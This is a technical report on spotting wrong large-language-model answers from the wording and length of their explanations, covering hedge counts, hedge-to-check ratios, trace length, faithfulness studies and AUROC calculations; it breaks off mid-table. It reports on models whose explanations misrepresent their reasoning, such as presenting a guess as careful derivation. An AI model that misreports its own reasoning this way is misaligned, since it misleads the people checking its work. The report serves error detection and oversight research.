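# Finding likely AI mistakes from the text of the model's own explanation

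## The task, the kinds of explanation and the measures of success

A large language model that answers a question usually also writes text supporting the answer, either because the user asked for reasons or because the model works through the problem in writing first. In this report, "explanation" means any such text. Explanations of wrong answers often differ in wording from explanations of right ones, and a program can measure some of the differences with very little computation, such as how often "might" or "perhaps" occurs, how long the text is, and what evidence it cites. Researchers use these measurements, called text signals, to guess which answers are wrong, so that people can focus their checking on those. A detector is any rule or classifier that makes this guess. Triage means accepting some answers automatically and sending the rest to a person.

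Research on classroom talk is a typical case of the problem. Researchers want to label every teacher utterance in a transcript with the "talk move" it makes, such as pressing a student for reasoning or restating what a student said. Trained educators do this well, but slowly. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had four models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) label the utterances and give a short reason for each label. This produced 30,300 labels with reasons, far more than most research groups could check by hand. Expert labels already existed for these transcripts, so the researchers could train a second, much simpler program to predict, from the words of the reason alone, whether the model's label matched the expert's. The best version of that program was correct on 81.1% of the 6,110 labels held back from training.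 The researchers propose accepting the labels that such a program passes and sending the others to human review.

The use of a second model to check the first one's work predates this approach. Builders of question-answering systems trained "calibrators", small models that estimated the chance that an answer was correct, often from the probability the system itself gave to the answer. The system could then abstain when the estimate was low, which is called selective prediction. With large language models, one can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Repeated sampling works, but Ahtisham and colleagues point out that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of samples, which they consider too much for real-time feedback to teachers. Once the model has written an explanation, using it takes little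 extra computation. Scoring the explanation as well as the answer was a small extension of earlier methods, and Xi Ye and Greg Durrett were among the early researchers to try it, with calibrators that read the model's explanation.

### Rationales, reasoning traces and thought summaries

Explanations come in three kinds, and a detector built for one may fail on another. A rationale is a short justification that a model writes alongside or after its answer. The reasons in the classroom study are rationales, most of them about a sentence long. A reasoning trace is the long working text that a "reasoning model" produces before it answers, including false starts and checks. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thought summary is a shortened version of a trace that the provider shows users instead of the original.

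The trace and the rationale for the same answer can differ in ways that matter for finding mistakes. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a judge model to look for such mismatches. The judge's instructions give the example of a model that guesses in its trace, then presents the guess in its reply as the product of careful reasoning. A detector that can read the trace might catch the guess, but the rationale alone shows only a tidy derivation.

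Most users of commercial models cannot get the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, no setting returns it. Developers can opt in to a summary written by a different model, and the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an opt-in summary, but each response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, including a token count. The length of a trace can therefore still serve as a signal when its text is hidden. Some providers do return the chain of thought itself, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents for its programming interface. Anyone with the hardware can also run open-weight models and observe the trace in full.

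It matters whether a detector reads a model's full trace or a summary of it. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested a detector on full traces from four models and thought summaries from three others. It found no words of doubt in 17.7% of the traces and 35.4% of the summaries. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, since no model appeared in both groups. The summaries also varied widely by model, with no words of doubt in 53.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary without words of doubt may reflect how the summarising model writes as much as how uncertain the original reasoning was.

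Users can still get a rationale from any model by asking for one in the prompt, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that several recent Claude models may decline a request to put their reasoning in the output. Anthropic bills for these refusals. The document gives a "reasoning" field in structured output as a common trigger, and the classroom study's prompt asked for a concise explanation in a field with that name. Anthropic still permits requests for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, so a team repeating the study today would do better to ask for "evidence".

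### Faithfulness and predictive value

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Triage depends only on whether the explanation's wording predicts a wrong answer, which is a separate question from faithfulness.

Evidence on faithfulness is not encouraging. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open models by tampering with their reasoning traces. It inserted a flawed argument for a conclusion other than the one the model had originally reached, let the model continue, and compared the result with the original. To pass, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent in both versions, or openly justify any change of position, and the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their reasoning and answer were inconsistent. After controlling for model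 and task, *RFEval* found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between faithfulness and accuracy.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They measured how much each step of a trace depended on earlier text beyond what the step's stated logic required. Greater hidden dependence was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but its association with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent. So even if an auditor could establish that an explanation was faithful, they would learn little about whether the answer was right. For example, a model that misunderstands what "restating" means, and applies that misunderstanding consistently, can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong label.

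An unfaithful explanation can still help identify mistakes. Its wording only has to correlate with the error, and a common cause is enough for that. Suppose a teacher's remark fits none of the talk moves well. The model is then more likely to mislabel it, and the model's explanation is likely to be vague or padded because there is little clear evidence in the transcript to cite. That vagueness would be a warning even if the model invented the reason after choosing the label.

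The wording of a reason can also contradict the label. Restating means repeating a student's words. In the classroom data, "verbatim" and "exactly" were typical of the reasons given for correct Restating labels, while "rephrase" and "clarify" were typical of the reasons for wrong ones. A reason that describes rephrasing is evidence against a Restating label, whether or not it reflects how the model chose the label. Ahtisham and colleagues likewise do not assume that the rationales reflect the model's internal process, and treat them as "observable linguistic artifacts".

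They are less careful with one of their examples. A rationale for a mislabelled utterance contains the words "might not be", which they read as a sign of the model's uncertainty. In context, the model is describing a student's question about whether a measurement might not be the whole volume of a floating object, so the doubt is the student's. If phrases like this turn out to predict errors across thousands of labels, a detector may as well use them, but that would not show that the model was expressing its own doubt.

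*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives further reason for caution about confessions. It examines how six frontier models misjudge the age of a text's author and how they explain the mistake once they learn of it. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and it also showed the strongest bias. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. The models gave these explanations after learning the right answer, so the explanations could not have served as a warning.

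*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to explanations, but it uses a different measure of success: whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. On average they did, with exceptions for some combinations of model and dataset. Predictability is the wrong target for triage, because a model with a stable misconception is easy to predict even though it is wrong.

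### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of wrong answers before any triage, is 20%. A detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

| | Flagged for review | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right answers | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, 60% here. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 120 of 240, or 50%. Coverage is the share of all answers accepted without review, 76%. Of those 760 accepted answers, 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10.5%. A reviewer who checked 240 answers at random would find about 48 wrong ones, compared with 120 using the detector. If the detector looks only for words of doubt, reviewers will never see the 80 confident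 errors it misses, which are wrong answers that show no sign of doubt.

These invented figures are close to a working system's results. Pandey and colleagues combined words of doubt with the model's stated confidence and accepted 71% of answers at 89.7% accuracy, a gain of 9.2 points. That implies that about 19.5% of all answers were wrong (the base rate), compared with 10.3% of the accepted ones.

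Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 30 of those and about 143 correct answers, and its precision would drop from 50% to 17%.

The classroom study shows why this matters when reading published results. Its best classifier had a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854, but it is unclear whether these figures describe the detection of wrong labels or of right ones. The abstract suggests wrong labels, while the results section suggests right ones, since it says high recall is valuable for keeping valid labels from being discarded. With the accuracy of 81.1%, the two figures imply that the detected class made up about 54% of the test set. Either about 46% or about 54% of the models' labels were therefore wrong, which is a very high base rate.

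If the figures refer to right labels, which seems the more natural reading, the classifier would accept 57% of all labels, and 19% of those it accepted would be wrong, compared with 46% of all labels. It would catch about 76% of the wrong labels, and about 82% of the labels it flagged would be wrong. If only 20% of all labels were wrong, and the classifier flagged right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, 57% of the flagged labels would be wrong.

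These measures all describe a detector at a single cut-off. Many detectors produce a graded score, which researchers usually summarise with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Unlike precision, it does not change just because wrong answers become rarer.

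For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC follows from the two flag rates. Let *t* be the share of wrong answers that it flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags. The detector ranks a random pair correctly when it flags the wrong answer and passes the right one, which has probability *t*(1 − *f*). It ties when it flags both or neither. Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2.

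With *t* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.15 the result is 0.725.

*CoRA* (2026) includes a test of how well surface features of reasoning traces predict correct answers. The signal was clearest in mathematics, while on medical and science questions many of the AUROCs lay between 0.50 and 0.60. By the same formula, a yes/no flag with an AUROC of 0.55 marks wrong answers only ten percentage points more often than right ones, for example 30% against 20%. At those rates, it would send 220 answers in the batch of 1,000 to review and lower the error rate among the rest from 20% to about 18%.

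Two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. A flag raised on 45% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones also has an AUROC of 0.725. It would send only 90 answers to review and leave an error rate of 12.1% among the 910 accepted. Whether a team should prefer it to the detector in the table depends on how the effort of a review compares with the harm from a missed error.

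## Counting hedges and other words of doubt

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "might", "perhaps" or "not sure". To turn hedges into a text signal, a program needs a list of words, a rule for matching them and a way to convert the matches into a score.

The list of words to count can come from linguists' studies of hedging, from a language model asked to name words of doubt, or from the explanations themselves. The program should match only whole words, so that it doesn't count "may" inside "maybe". If the list contains both "likely" and "most likely", the program should look for the longer phrase first and count it once.

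Longer texts contain more hedges, so most methods adjust the count for length. Suppose a 200-word explanation has ten sentences, with "might" twice in one sentence and "probably" once in another. The raw count is 3, the density is 15 hedges per 1,000 words, and the share of sentences with a hedge is 20%. The crudest score records only whether the text contains a hedge. These four scores can rank the same explanations differently, which is one reason published results on hedging are hard to compare.

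None of them registers whose doubt a word expresses, which was the problem with the student's question about the floating object.

### Which words go with wrong answers

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) counted hedges in full reasoning traces from two models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The traces covered 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, of which the models solved about 70%. They also covered 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many disciplines, on which the models were right about 9% of the time.

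The list of hedges had about forty entries, drawn from linguistic studies. It included verbs such as "might", "could" and "seems", adverbs such as "possibly" and "probably", and phrases such as "it appears that". The score was the share of a trace's sentences that contained at least one entry. Traces with more hedging were right less often for both models on both benchmarks, but the correlations were small.

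The last column of the table below converts each correlation into an approximate AUROC, to allow comparison with other studies. If hedging scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a correlation of size *r* with a share *p* of right answers puts the two averages *d* standard deviations apart, where

*d* = *r* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²)),

and the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

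| Questions | Model | Right answers | Correlation of hedging with correctness | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The correlation in the last row is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation's weakening from −0.24 to −0.10 overstates the loss of signal, because correlations shrink when one outcome is rare. Even so, a detector with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.65 is weak.

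The word list may be part of the problem. It includes "would", "should", "almost" and "essentially", but "the sum would then be 12" expresses no doubt.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then tested every word that occurred often enough, dividing the accuracy of the traces containing it by the average accuracy for that model and benchmark. Averaged over the four combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck", 0.72 for "hard", and 0.77 for both "likely" and "probably". The ratio for "guess" was lowest for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, at 0.42, where traces containing the word were right about 30% of the time.

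The researchers found no comparable set of words for right answers. Only "so" went with higher accuracy in all four combinations, and the effect was small enough that it could be due to chance. Words such as "therefore", "solve" and "equation" also went with higher accuracy on average, but the researchers attribute this to subject matter, since both models did slightly better than average on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Right answers may lack telltale words because a model that has made a mistake without noticing it writes "therefore" as readily as a model that is right, whereas "stuck" tends to appear only when something has gone badly.

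Subject matter probably affects the list of doubtful words too. The 25 strongest include "four", "per", "positions" and "combination", which seem to reflect counting problems more than doubt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of the Omni-MATH problems in discrete mathematics, which includes counting, compared with 78% in algebra. A learned word list can therefore work partly by identifying hard topics, which may stop helping when the questions change.

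A very simple rule, which predicts that an answer is wrong if any of the five strongest words appears in the trace, still did fairly well. The researchers scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect yes/no predictions. The rule reached 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, while a cut-off on the model's stated confidence reached only 0.065 and 0.085. The researchers appear to have picked the words from the same traces they tested the rule on, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated.

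They also tested the emotional tone of the trace. A second model, o3-mini, rated the most positive and most negative moments of each trace and noted which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone was steady or rose slightly. On Humanity's Last Exam, tone made no visible difference to accuracy. Since this signal also needs a second model to read every trace, there is little reason to use it instead of a word count.

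### The ratio of hedges to checks

A model may write "maybe the answer is 12" and then substitute 12 back into the equation to check it. A plain hedge count treats this the same as a doubt the model never resolved. SELFDOUBT, the detector from Pandey and colleagues, also counts phrases that indicate checking, which is meant to separate the two cases.

Its word lists start with seed words. The researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an uncertain speaker uses and 50 words that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the four models included it in at least three of their five lists. To remove oddities, they used an embedding model, which represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for each group and kept the ten words closest to the average.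 The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "presumably", and the check seeds include "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

The next step adapts the lists to the model under study, because models express doubt in different ways. From 90 of the model's traces, the program collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. It then computes

Δ = (similarity to the average check seed) − (similarity to the average hedge seed).

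The program adds phrases with a clearly positive Δ to the list of checks and those with a clearly negative Δ to the list of hedges, and discards the rest. The method doesn't require knowing which of the 90 answers were right, so it avoids the most expensive part of building a detector. It still involves some human judgment, because the researchers set the cut-offs for each model after inspecting the phrases.

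With *h* hedges and *v* checks in a trace, the score is

ratio = *h* / (*v* + 1).

A trace with 6 hedges and 2 checks scores 6/3 = 2.0, and one with 1 hedge and 3 checks scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the first is riskier. Adding 1 to the number of checks prevents division by zero. The ratio also adjusts roughly for length, since longer traces tend to have more hedges and more checks.

The full SELFDOUBT score also uses the confidence that the model states as a percentage. To put the ratio and the stated confidence on the same scale, the program expresses each as a number of standard deviations from that model's average. Suppose the ratio averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the stated confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the model states 90% for both of the traces above, each gets +0.5. The first trace then loses 2 for its high ratio and ends at −1.5. The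 second gains 1.5 for its low ratio and ends at +2.0, so it looks much safer despite the same stated confidence.

Adapting the lists matters most when the ratio is used alone. On thought summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.83 with the adapted lists and 0.70 with only the seed words. The full score changed little on average, because stated confidence made up for the weaker lists.

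#### Traces without a single hedge

Pandey and colleagues tested the method on 5,455 answers from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Traces with no hedges, which always have a ratio of zero, made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them led to right answers.

One of the researchers' annotators re-examined the 54 apparent errors in this group. The annotator blamed 30 on faulty answer keys or grading and 16 on ambiguous questions, leaving only 8 clear mistakes by the models. That would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But the annotator did not re-examine the answers that the benchmarks had marked right, so the review could only improve the figure. This rule cannot catch mistakes like the 8 clear ones, in which the models stated an average confidence of 98%.

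The share of traces without hedges varies widely by model, as the earlier figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show. Of the hedge-free answers, 98.1% were right for Claude and 90.3% for the small open model Qwen3 4B, although only 4.3% of Qwen's traces were hedge-free. Gemini produced only 7 hedge-free summaries, and the benchmarks marked 4 of those answers right. The annotator attributed all 3 errors to grading, so the rule failed on Gemini because it almost never applied. Seven answers are too few to judge how accurate it would have been.

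Hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong, even though the hedge-free group is highly accurate. About 19.5% of all answers, or roughly 1,064, were wrong. Only 54 of those had no hedges, so a rule that flags any trace with a hedge catches about 95% of the errors. But it also flags about 70% of the right answers, and three-quarters of the answers it flags are right. Its AUROC, by the formula for yes/no detectors, is (1 + 0.95 − 0.70)/2, or about 0.63. The absence of hedges is still a good reason to accept an answer from most of these models, and Pandey and colleagues use it only as the first stage of a two-stage acceptance procedure.

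#### Comparison with other signals

The full ratio does better than a yes/no rule because it distinguishes a trace with one hedge from a trace with twenty. The table compares the ratio with the main alternatives. Each "run" is one model on one benchmark. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question, and here it needed ten samples per question.

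| Signal | AUROC, all 21 runs | Full traces (12 runs) | Thought summaries (9 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge ratio plus stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

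The combined score beat semantic entropy in 17 of 21 runs (*p* = 0.001), using about a tenth of the compute. It also beat stated confidence alone (*p* < 0.001), so the words in the trace add information beyond the stated percentage.

The combined score's lead over length plus stated confidence was not significant (*p* = 0.15). It did better on full traces (*p* = 0.026), but on summaries it did worse in six of nine runs. A team that can obtain only summaries has no clear reason to build word lists, since length and stated confidence work as well.

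Pandey and colleagues also compared the average accuracy of the accepted answers over all possible cut-offs. SELFDOUBT and semantic entropy both scored about 0.899, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.069). They describe this as equivalent quality, which is a fair reading of the averages, but a non-significant test alone cannot establish equivalence. The *p*-values are also probably somewhat too small, because the 21 runs share models and questions and so are not independent.

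The comparison does not include a plain hedge count, so it is unclear how much the checking phrases contribute. The ratio is also sensitive to the cut-offs the researchers chose for the word lists. When they scaled the cut-offs between 0.5 and 1.5 times their chosen values, the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 12.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for the combined score. This is a good reason to use the ratio together with stated confidence.

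### Hedges in final answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined how often a model's short final answers include a warning. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely". They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge.

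The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The other 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Treating a hedge as a yes/no flag gives

AUROC = (1 + 0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.568.

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a scale with a third level for assertive wording such as "definitely". The third level evidently did not help. Sending every hedged answer to a reviewer would mean checking about 17% of the answers, and the error rate among the rest would fall only from about 44% to 40%.

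Counting hedges fails even more clearly on incomplete questions. When a model answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" without asking which chief, it is guessing. Yet the models hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

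Hedges also cause false alarms. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 explained how to bring on a sneeze. It correctly chose looking towards sunlight and gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly. But its answer included "I think" and "not completely confident", so it scored low on a measure based on wording.

#### Why the results differ so much

An AUROC of 0.56 is far below the 0.77 that Pandey and colleagues obtained from full traces. One likely reason is that a trace records false starts and second thoughts, which a concise answer usually leaves out. Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because the results also differ for gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both studies. The hedge ratio in its traces had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.81 on the three benchmarks, yet 80% of its wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no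 hedge.

The questions differed too. In a reasoning problem, a mistake may lead to a contradiction that the model then mentions, but a wrongly recalled fact need not conflict with anything else the model writes. Some of the factual questions also came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where confident mistakes are especially likely.

Part of the gap comes from measurement. A yes/no flag discards information, and even on reasoning tasks the flag for any hedge had an AUROC of only about 0.63. Definitions of a hedge also differ. Sadi and colleagues' raters put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement, whereas both other word lists treat it as a hedge, so the 75.3% includes some answers with mild signs of doubt. The raters' agreement was only moderate at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it became perfect after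 they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. For now, the results from reasoning traces should not be taken as evidence about short answers or one-sentence rationales.

#### Hedges based on a calibrated score

Hedges in answers can be informative if something reliable determines them. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) built a question-answering system that has a model write down relevant facts from memory before it answers. A small trained program gives each fact a confidence score, using signals such as how often the model repeats the fact over six attempts. The system turns the score into one of three phrases ("I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly") and prompts the model to match that wording in its answer.

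| Wording in the answer | Right, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Right, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The three phrases track accuracy well, but mostly because of the scores they are based on, so this doesn't show that models choose their hedges well without help. The method also required repeated sampling and labelled training data, so the signal is no longer easy to obtain.

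In the bottom row, Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, and about four in ten of those were wrong. The hedge-free rule is therefore of little use here, though in traces from multi-step reasoning the absence of these phrases was usually a good sign.

### Doubt, difficulty and length

Models trained to reason at length express doubt more often than ordinary models. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared the two types within the same model families, using 15,282 outputs from 15 small open-weight models. GPT-4o labelled each output for behaviours such as planning, correcting an earlier step and expressing doubt. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of outputs, and ordinary models in 4% to 28%. The researchers put the increase at three to seven times.

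Models can differ in how often they express doubt after only the first stage of later training, in which a model imitates example outputs. Two versions of a model called OLMo-3 had the same starting point and had both gone through only this stage. The version trained on reasoning examples expressed doubt in 33.1% of its outputs, and the other in 1.0%.

Outputs that expressed doubt were right less often, by 13.9 percentage points for language models and 16.1 points for models that also process images. Nyandwi and colleagues see this as a criticism of reasoning training, which encourages a behaviour that is not associated with success. A detector, however, can use the negative link between doubt and correctness to find likely mistakes. But doubt has become very common. If a model expresses some doubt in 85% of its traces, the presence of a hedge does little to narrow down the answers to review,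 so a detector has to rely on how much doubt there is.

The researchers also tested whether doubt signals a bad attempt or just a hard question. They had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. For the ordinary version of the model, attempts with doubt were 9.4 percentage points less accurate than attempts without it. In reasoning mode, the two groups were about equally accurate (a difference of 0.6 points, well within chance), which suggests that doubt in this mode mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem.

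A signal of difficulty is still useful for triage, because a batch normally contains easy and hard questions, and the hard ones produce more errors. It is of little use for choosing the best of several attempts at one question. It should also work less well when all the questions in a batch are about equally hard. That may partly explain why hedging barely separated the few right answers from the many wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam. The median share of hedged sentences on that test was about 20%, twice the share on the easier Omni-MATH.

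How often doubt appears also varies with model size. In one family of reasoning models, it appeared in 66.7% of outputs from the 2-billion-parameter version and 43.7% from the 32-billion-parameter version. A cut-off chosen for one model will therefore flag a different share of answers from another, even within the same family.

Nyandwi and colleagues found a much stronger link between correctness and what they call confidence calibration, meaning that the certainty a model expresses fits the strength of its reasoning. Language-model outputs with this quality were right 99.6% of the time, and those without it 20.0%. This measure cannot serve as a detector as it stands, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it assigned the labels, and nobody has that answer at the time of triage. Seeing that an output was wrong almost certainly affected GPT-4o's judgment of whether the model's certainty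 was justified.

Length could also explain a link between hedges and mistakes, because models often write more when a problem is hard for them, and a longer trace offers more chances for a hedge to appear. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tested this by comparing the density of expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "let me reconsider" in right and wrong traces, after adjusting for the length of the trace, the model and the problem. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more of these expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones (*p* < 0.001). Length alone therefore does not account for the extra hedges in wrong traces, at least on those puzzles.

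On a second task, which tested reasoning about relations between items, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.33). Each model made only five to eight mistakes, so the test had little power. Repetition was the clearer sign of a mistake on this task. The share of five-word sequences that repeated earlier text was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length.

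Wang's result on the puzzles comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, with one attempt per model. Nyandwi and colleagues compared repeated attempts by one model at the same problem and found that doubt made no difference between them. Both results would follow if a model hedges more on the problems that are hard for that particular model. Wang's list also contains words that Pandey and colleagues might count as checks, since "let me reconsider" can introduce either a correction or a doubt.

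## Using the length of the explanation

The explanation's length, which Wang had to adjust for, is itself a text signal and the easiest one to compute, because a program only has to count tokens. Some providers report the count even when they hide the trace. In Pandey and colleagues' comparison, length alone did worse than the hedge ratio, but length combined with stated confidence came close to the best score.

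### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

The simplest reason for a link between length and mistakes is the difficulty of the question. A hard question takes more steps, and the model is also more likely to get it wrong. If difficulty were the only reason, length would help identify hard questions, but it wouldn't help tell good attempts at the same question from bad ones.

A long trace can also result from a failed search. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek-R1 reasons, suggests two ways this happens. The model may start with a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check, and finish with a different one.

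Training could produce the same pattern. Many reasoning models learn by attempting problems while an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, divides the reward or penalty for each attempt by the attempt's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00025 per token for one of 4,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also rewards short right answers more per token than long ones. Length would then predict mistakes because of the training formula, and might not do so in a model trained differently.

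### Length before and after reasoning training

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) studied six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six were built on Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, so the researchers could compare the reasoning models with the ones they were built from. The ten datasets were mostly knowledge questions, including medical exams, school science and trivia.

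Length was a poor signal before reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, length had an average AUROC of 0.558. In OpenThinker2, one of the larger reasoning models, the average was 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.810 on the trivia set TriviaQA. Averaged over datasets and prompts, length came within two or three points of stated confidence for every model. It also worked about as well when the prompt did not ask for a confidence, so a team can use it without changing its prompts.

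Stated confidence and trace length work better together. Devic and colleagues put them on a common scale, much as SELFDOUBT does, and combined them so that high confidence and a short trace both count in an answer's favour. For the four larger models, the combination beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 cases (four models, three prompts and ten datasets), but these cases share models and questions, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Combining the signals helps because they are only loosely correlated. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped to separate right from wrong. In Pandey and colleagues' comparison, adding length to stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.03.

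#### Words where the text could branch

Devic and colleagues then tested why length works, starting with "forking tokens" such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". These tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations.

For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 strongest forking tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly higher than length did. Counting only the best token for each dataset, which was "maybe" on seven of the ten, gave 0.724. The 0.724 is slightly inflated because the researchers picked each token after seeing which answers were right.

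Their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that forking tokens are a key reason why length predicts mistakes. The number of forking tokens and the length had a median rank correlation above 0.8, as expected, since longer texts contain more of most words. Adding the number of forking tokens to length raised the AUROC only from 0.728 to 0.739. Because the two measures are nearly interchangeable, the comparison cannot show which explains the other.

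*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a count of hedges in Qwen3-8B's output had an AUROC of 0.81. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. This seems too strong a conclusion to apply to hedges in general, because Wang found extra doubt in wrong traces after adjusting for length, at least on visual puzzles, and Pandey and colleagues' hedge ratio clearly beat length on full traces. Still, a team that builds a hedge counter should always check whether it predicts errors better than a token count.

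#### Controlling for difficulty

To test whether an explanation's length only reflects the question's difficulty, Devic and colleagues had OpenThinker2 answer 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had already sorted into difficulty levels. Explanations that led to right answers were longer at harder levels, so length does track difficulty. But within every level, even the hardest, length still predicted mistakes better than chance.

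The researchers acknowledge that this control is rough. Two questions that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2, and length could reflect that difference. Other researchers have run a cleaner test using repeated attempts at the same question.

#### Removing GRPO's length bias

Devic and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by length. If dividing by length caused the signal, Dr. GRPO should have weakened it.

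| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC of length | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
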